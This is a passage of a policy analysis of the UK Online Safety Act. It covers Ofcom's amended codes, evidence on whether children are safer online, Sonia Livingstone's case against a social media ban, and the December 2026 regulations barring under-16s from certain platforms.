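Ofcom also told its critics that it would revise the codes in stages. The campaigners thought this too slow, because much of the evidence already existed. On 2 June 2025 a minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, told the Lords that Ofcom would consult on the risks of livestreaming before the summer recess, as Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025) records. Four weeks later Ofcom published its proposals, the Additional Safety Measures, and took comments until 20 October.

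The proposals addressed some of the gaps. DIGIT reported that services would have to stop people from commenting on, reacting to or recording children's livestreams, and from sending gifts. Ofcom also wanted robust age checks to support the protections against grooming, and bans for users who share child sexual abuse material.

Ofcom decided on two measures before the rest. In May 2026 it recommended that certain services detect intimate images shared without consent by using hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known images. McGlynn had pressed the issue of such images in 2021. In June Ofcom told services to prepare for crises in which illegal or harmful posts suddenly multiply, and its *Statement* (2026) added this measure to the children's codes as well.

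The government laid a larger package before Parliament on 16 November 2026. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, described amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technology, which finds illegal material without waiting for a report. Several of the changes bear on the campaigners' objections:

- **Strangers.** Services that do not protect all users from unwanted contact should use highly effective age assurance to find the accounts that need protection. This should help a 12-year-old who signed up as an adult. Murray did not say that the protections would cover more services.
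- **Feeds.** Services should keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while they assess it. This changes how an algorithm behaves, but only for items that may be illegal, so it does nothing about a feed full of lawful dieting videos.
- **Livestreaming.** Murray did not mention it. By September the government had announced its own restrictions on livestreams for children, according to Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Livestreaming Services* (2026).

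If neither House objects within 40 days, the changes take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended codes, which means mid-January 2027 at the earliest. A child who was 13 when the Act became law will be 16 by then. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a wider range of harms.

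## The results so far and the planned ban for under-16s, 2026

On 14 May 2026, nearly ten months after the children's codes came into force, the Digital Futures for Children centre published the second part of Wood's study. Wood looked for changes to child safety and privacy on 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, between 2024 and 2026. As in 2024, Wood questioned the companies and read their public announcements. Only five platforms replied, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), and several large ones said they lacked the resources.

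### What the companies changed

Wood recorded 108 changes. At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, optional tools overtook by-default protections as the most common kind of change, and parental controls were the largest group of these tools. The other platforms still mostly added by-default protections, especially age checks, as Posos Devrani (2026) pointed out in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, published in the journal *Internet Policy Review*.

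Wood found 12 kinds of age assurance, and 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one, most often an estimate of age from the user's face. But LSE reported that 11 platforms relied on self-declaration alone, so a 10-year-old could get in by typing a false date of birth.

A count of changes gives the same weight to a large change and a trivial one. Suppose an app makes every teenager's account private in 2021, then adds ten optional parental controls over the next five years. The count for the later period would show only tools, which would look like a retreat, even though the private accounts are still in place and may protect more children than all ten controls together. Posos Devrani similarly suggested that the four big companies may have already built most of their defaults and turned to measures that are "easier to announce and harder to verify". But they still had defaults left to add,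 such as switching off autoplay for 16- and 17-year-olds, which the government now plans to require.

A count also cannot show whether children are safer. Posos Devrani argued that the system rewards companies for the changes they report, whether or not anyone has checked the results, and wanted researchers to have a legal right to platform data, building on the right EU law already gives them for the largest platforms. Posos Devrani also wanted Parliament to abolish the safe harbour, as Wood now recommends, because it leads companies to do no more than the codes require. This worry is reasonable, but the figures do not show that the safe harbour caused the move to parental controls. The children's codes applied for less than half of the period Wood studied, and companies also had to consider EU rules.

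5Rights titled its announcement of the study *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, but wrote in it that children's safety "has not yet significantly improved" and blamed weak enforcement. The centre made 21 recommendations. LSE and 5Rights quoted Wood in their announcements, not Livingstone, so the recommendation to abolish the safe harbour should be credited to Wood and the centre.

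### Whether children are safer

The most direct evidence on the Act's results comes from Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October. It is the first of these reports, which the Act requires at least every three years. At a hearing on 3 November, Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords committee now examining the Act, gave the report's main finding, that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the children's safety duties came into force (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

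Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, told the committee that a lack of improvement might not mean the Act has failed, because online harms are multiplying and the Act may be holding them back. That is possible, but without a comparison, such as a similar country without such a law, people could use the same argument to excuse almost any result.

Internet Matters, a British non-profit, surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents in April and May 2026. Lai (2026) reported in *One year of the Protection of Children Codes* that 52% of the children had encountered at least one harm covered by the Act in the past 12 months. A quarter had encountered primary priority content, such as pornography or self-harm material, and 45% had encountered priority content, such as violence or hate speech, with some children in both groups. The 12 months began before the codes took effect,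 so some of these experiences may predate them. The organisation had separately found that 68% of children were seeing more safety measures, such as better reporting tools and content filters. Children can notice new safeguards and still encounter harm, so these results do not contradict Ofcom's finding.

The results for age checks are better, at least where services use them properly. Ofcom concluded in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) that highly effective checks work when services implement them well, but that no method rules out evasion. It also said social media companies had failed to enforce their own minimum ages. Lai reported that 33% of 9- to 12-year-olds used TikTok, 24% Snapchat and 23% Instagram, all of which set a minimum age of 13. In another Internet Matters study, cited by Posos Devrani, almost half of children thought age checks were easy to get round, and about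 a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let their child bypass one.

Livingstone's recent figures are mostly about other countries. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries. The share who had been upset by something online in the past month rose from 7% in 2020 to 23%. Livingstone called this a sharp rise and said it was vital to improve children's safety online "more effectively". She also noted that fewer parents now talk to their children about what they do online (50%, down from 66%) and that more rely on parental controls. If so, Wood's four companies are adding tools that parents want, but parental controls are a poor substitute for talking to children about what happens online. The survey provides little evidence about the Online Safety Act, because EU law governs online services in most of Europe.

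### Who gets the blame

At the November hearing, three people who had helped to shape the Act blamed its implementation more than its design. Wright said the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do. Lorna Woods, a law professor who had developed the idea of a duty of care with Perrin, said Ofcom had concentrated on takedown systems and highly effective age checks, which the Act names explicitly. Damian Collins, who had chaired the joint committee in 2021, thought Ofcom had misread the law when it denied that platforms must search proactively for illegal content.

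Wright admitted that he was perhaps not the Act's most impartial observer, and Woods made a similar admission. People who design a law have an obvious reason to blame whoever applies it. Woods's observation is still useful because anyone can check it against the codes, and it suggests a remedy. If Ofcom acts mainly on what Parliament spells out, Parliament could spell out more about algorithms and design. Woods also thought it was too early to judge the Act, because the codes came late and enforcement had only just begun.

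Kidron gave evidence at the same session. UK Parliament's *The Online Safety Act*, a summary of the inquiry, lists neither Livingstone nor the Digital Futures for Children centre among the witnesses at the three November sessions. The summary shows only three written submissions, but their reference numbers run as high as 167, so either may have written to the committee. The centre's research manager, Kim Sylwander, gave evidence in March to an earlier Commons inquiry into age limits.

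### Livingstone's case against rushing into a ban

The campaign for a ban grew quickly after Australia closed under-16s' social media accounts on 10 December 2025. On 21 January 2026 the House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for an amendment from the Conservative peer Lord Nash to introduce a similar ban in the UK. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s*, MPs rejected the amendment in favour of a compromise that required ministers to consult and then introduce restrictions of some kind.

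Two days after the Lords vote, Livingstone's *The UK shouldn't rush to a social media ban* (2026) called for caution, more evidence and listening to the children affected. The next day, Lindsay (2026), in *Children's Needs and Rights*, put on a blog what appears to be the full post, judging by its date and close match with LSE's abstract.

In this text, Livingstone argues that there is plenty of evidence for both the benefits and the harms of social media but none that bans improve children's lives. She says a ban would cut children off from things they value and might push some of them, especially the most vulnerable, towards worse parts of the internet. It would also leave the platforms' "exploitative algorithmic and data practices" untouched. She made a similar point to Parliament in 2021. She wants better design, enforcement of the existing rules and new rules for generative AI. She declines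 to judge the "rights and wrongs" of Ofcom's actions. She sees some improvements but thinks it unclear that social media has become much safer for children.

She asked which services a ban would cover, why the limit should be 16, whether age assurance was good enough, and what society would offer children instead. She was scathing about people who tell children to play outside or read a book, because many British children have few places to go and difficult lives at home.

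Livingstone's case on age is weaker. She preferred 13 partly because research suggests that children in their early teens are at greatest risk. But Rebecca Foljambe, a GP who campaigns for a ban, told MPs that the most damaging ages were 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media age restrictions* (2026). If Foljambe is right, a limit of 13 would protect most of the girls in those age ranges and none of the boys. Livingstone also argued that a ban would exclude teenagers from political debate just as the UK considers lowering the voting age to 16. But 16-year-olds could still use social media under the ban, and EU Kids Online found that only a minority of children follow the news or discuss politics online.

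Australia's ban was six weeks old when Livingstone wrote, so nobody could have known much about its effects. In May, Mariya Stoilova, who has written with Livingstone, said in European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2026) that Australia had removed millions of accounts, but researchers still did not know whether children's wellbeing or behaviour had changed. That is a good reason to wait for the Australian evaluation, but not to prefer the alternatives, because Ofcom's findings do not show that regulating design has made children safer either. The better argument for the alternatives is that children would lose less if these failed than if a ban did.

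Foljambe argued against waiting for university research, which she said takes too long. She told MPs that doctors' experience counts as evidence, and that researchers could never have run an experiment on the effects of childhood trauma either. Her argument is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect proof that social media does harm. It is weaker support for the claim that a ban would reduce the harm, because children may move to other services, and doctors see the children who are ill rather than those social media has helped. Sylwander told the same committee that vulnerable children are the most exposed to harm online but also report the most benefit.

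### What children and parents want

EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media* summarises a report by Livingstone, Elisabeth Staksrud and Kjartan Ólafsson. It uses answers from 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries, collected between April 2025 and April 2026. A third said they would feel safer online with age restrictions, and 45% disagreed. The three researchers concluded that bans "are unlikely to be effective or sufficient on their own", and recommended safety by design alongside education and support. They accepted that a ban that worked might address some risks for some younger children.

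The survey is good evidence of what children think, but it cannot show whether a ban would work because most of the children had never lived under one. EU Kids Online also warned that its findings do not establish whether social media causes harm. LSE's news item on the report, *EU Kids Online*, described "a majority" of children as agreeing that a ban would limit their freedom and rights, but Lisbon Council's *Children's views on restrictions on social media* puts the figure at 45%.

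After its own consultation, the British government reached a very different conclusion. On 15 June 2026 it announced that it would ban social media companies from serving under-16s, saying the companies had had their chance to protect children and failed. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026), ministers cited more than 116,000 responses and the support of nine in ten parents.

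People with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation. Parentkind, a parents' charity that favours a ban, told MPs that 67% of parents in its polling supported a full ban, which is still a large majority. Much of the variation in the young people's answers comes from differences in the questions.

| Source | Who answered | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Parents | Would support a ban for under-16s | 9 in 10 agree |
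| Parentkind, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Parents | Support a full ban | 67% agree |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Young people | Under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms | Two-thirds agree |
| EU Kids Online | Children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries | Would feel safer online with restrictions | 33% agree, 45% disagree |

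A 15-year-old who wants one notorious app closed to children but wants to keep the others would agree with the third statement, so agreement with it is weak evidence that young people want the ban the government chose.

Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner, called the June announcement a positive response to what children had told her, but said the measures would be only as strong as their enforcement. She wanted to go further by barring under-18s from any online service with harmful features until the service proved it was safe. In PoliticsHome's *Banning under-16s social media lets tech firms off hook*, Ian Russell, whose daughter Molly died after viewing self-harm material online, opposed a ban because it might expose children to even more toxic content.

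### The regulations of December 2026

On 7 December the government, now under Andy Burnham, announced regulations that it would lay before Parliament the next day. From 26 May 2027, the platforms they cover must use highly effective age checks to keep under-16s from holding accounts. In *Childhood first* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), ministers said they expected the regulations to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Facebook, X, Reddit, Threads, Twitch, Discord and Pinterest. Ofcom will publish the final list of platforms in May.

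The rules apply to platforms where users can see other people's posts and which have either an infinite feed or "persuasive features", such as likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms, together with prominent ways to interact. Self (2026) reports in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* that a platform escapes the ban if it drops the features that trigger it. This partly answers Livingstone's complaint that a ban leaves the business model unchanged, since companies now have a reason to build plainer platforms. It is unclear whether any large company will give up its feed to keep its 14-year-old users.

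Livingstone had also said in January that Australian children could still watch TikTok and YouTube without an account. The British government has promised further regulations by May to stop platforms from offering features such as infinite feeds to people who have not signed in. It also plans to stop under-16s from livestreaming or talking to strangers on any service, including games, unless the company can show that the feature is safe for them. De Souza's proposal also puts the burden of proof on companies.

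The ban leaves out online games and messaging apps. Internet Matters found that 22% of the harms children reported had happened on gaming platforms and 20% on messaging services, compared with 85% on social media. Children with disabilities or special educational needs were twice as likely as others to encounter harm in games. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and warned that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms.

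### Better enforcement or a ban

The weak results can be used to argue for or against a ban. If exposure to harmful content has not fallen, perhaps the companies will never make their services safe and children should stay off them, or perhaps Ofcom has barely begun to enforce a law that could work. Parent Zone's *Is a social media ban for under-16s the right move?*, which names Livingstone among the academics with serious objections, adds that a ban could delay progress, because companies would argue that it is disproportionate to make them spend millions on complying with rules that are about to change.

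The results support enforcement more than a ban, mainly because a ban depends on enforcement. The same companies that let in 10-year-olds will have to exclude 15-year-olds, under the same regulator, and that is harder. A pornography site can ask anyone who looks under 25 for further proof of age without inconveniencing many of its older customers. A social media app that did this would stop nearly every 16- and 17-year-old, who are entitled to an account and, as Ofcom noted, cannot prove their age with a credit card. Walsh (2026) recalled in *The New UK Prime Minister Inherits a Social Media Ban* that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, conceded in June that some children would remain on the platforms.

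The ban has one practical advantage over the present rules, which is that Ofcom can check compliance more easily. It can run a test to find out whether a 14-year-old can open an account, whereas deciding whether a company has taken proportionate steps to make its feed safe for a 14-year-old requires the company's data and a view on what is proportionate. Livingstone cited the failure of the existing limit of 13 as a reason for doubt, but platforms have largely treated that limit as a term of their own service. The new limit comes with mandatory checks and the same maximum fines as the rest of the Act. The government is also giving Ofcom another £20 million next year, paid for by industry, and in June it asked for an urgent review of the regulator's enforcement, so it has not treated the ban as an alternative to enforcing the present rules.

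Enforcement alone would not be enough either, because even if Ofcom enforced the codes perfectly, it would achieve only what they require. A 14-year-old whose feed fills with lawful dieting videos needs a code that deals with that feed. An effective ban would keep her away from the feed only until she turned 16, whether or not she had recovered by then.
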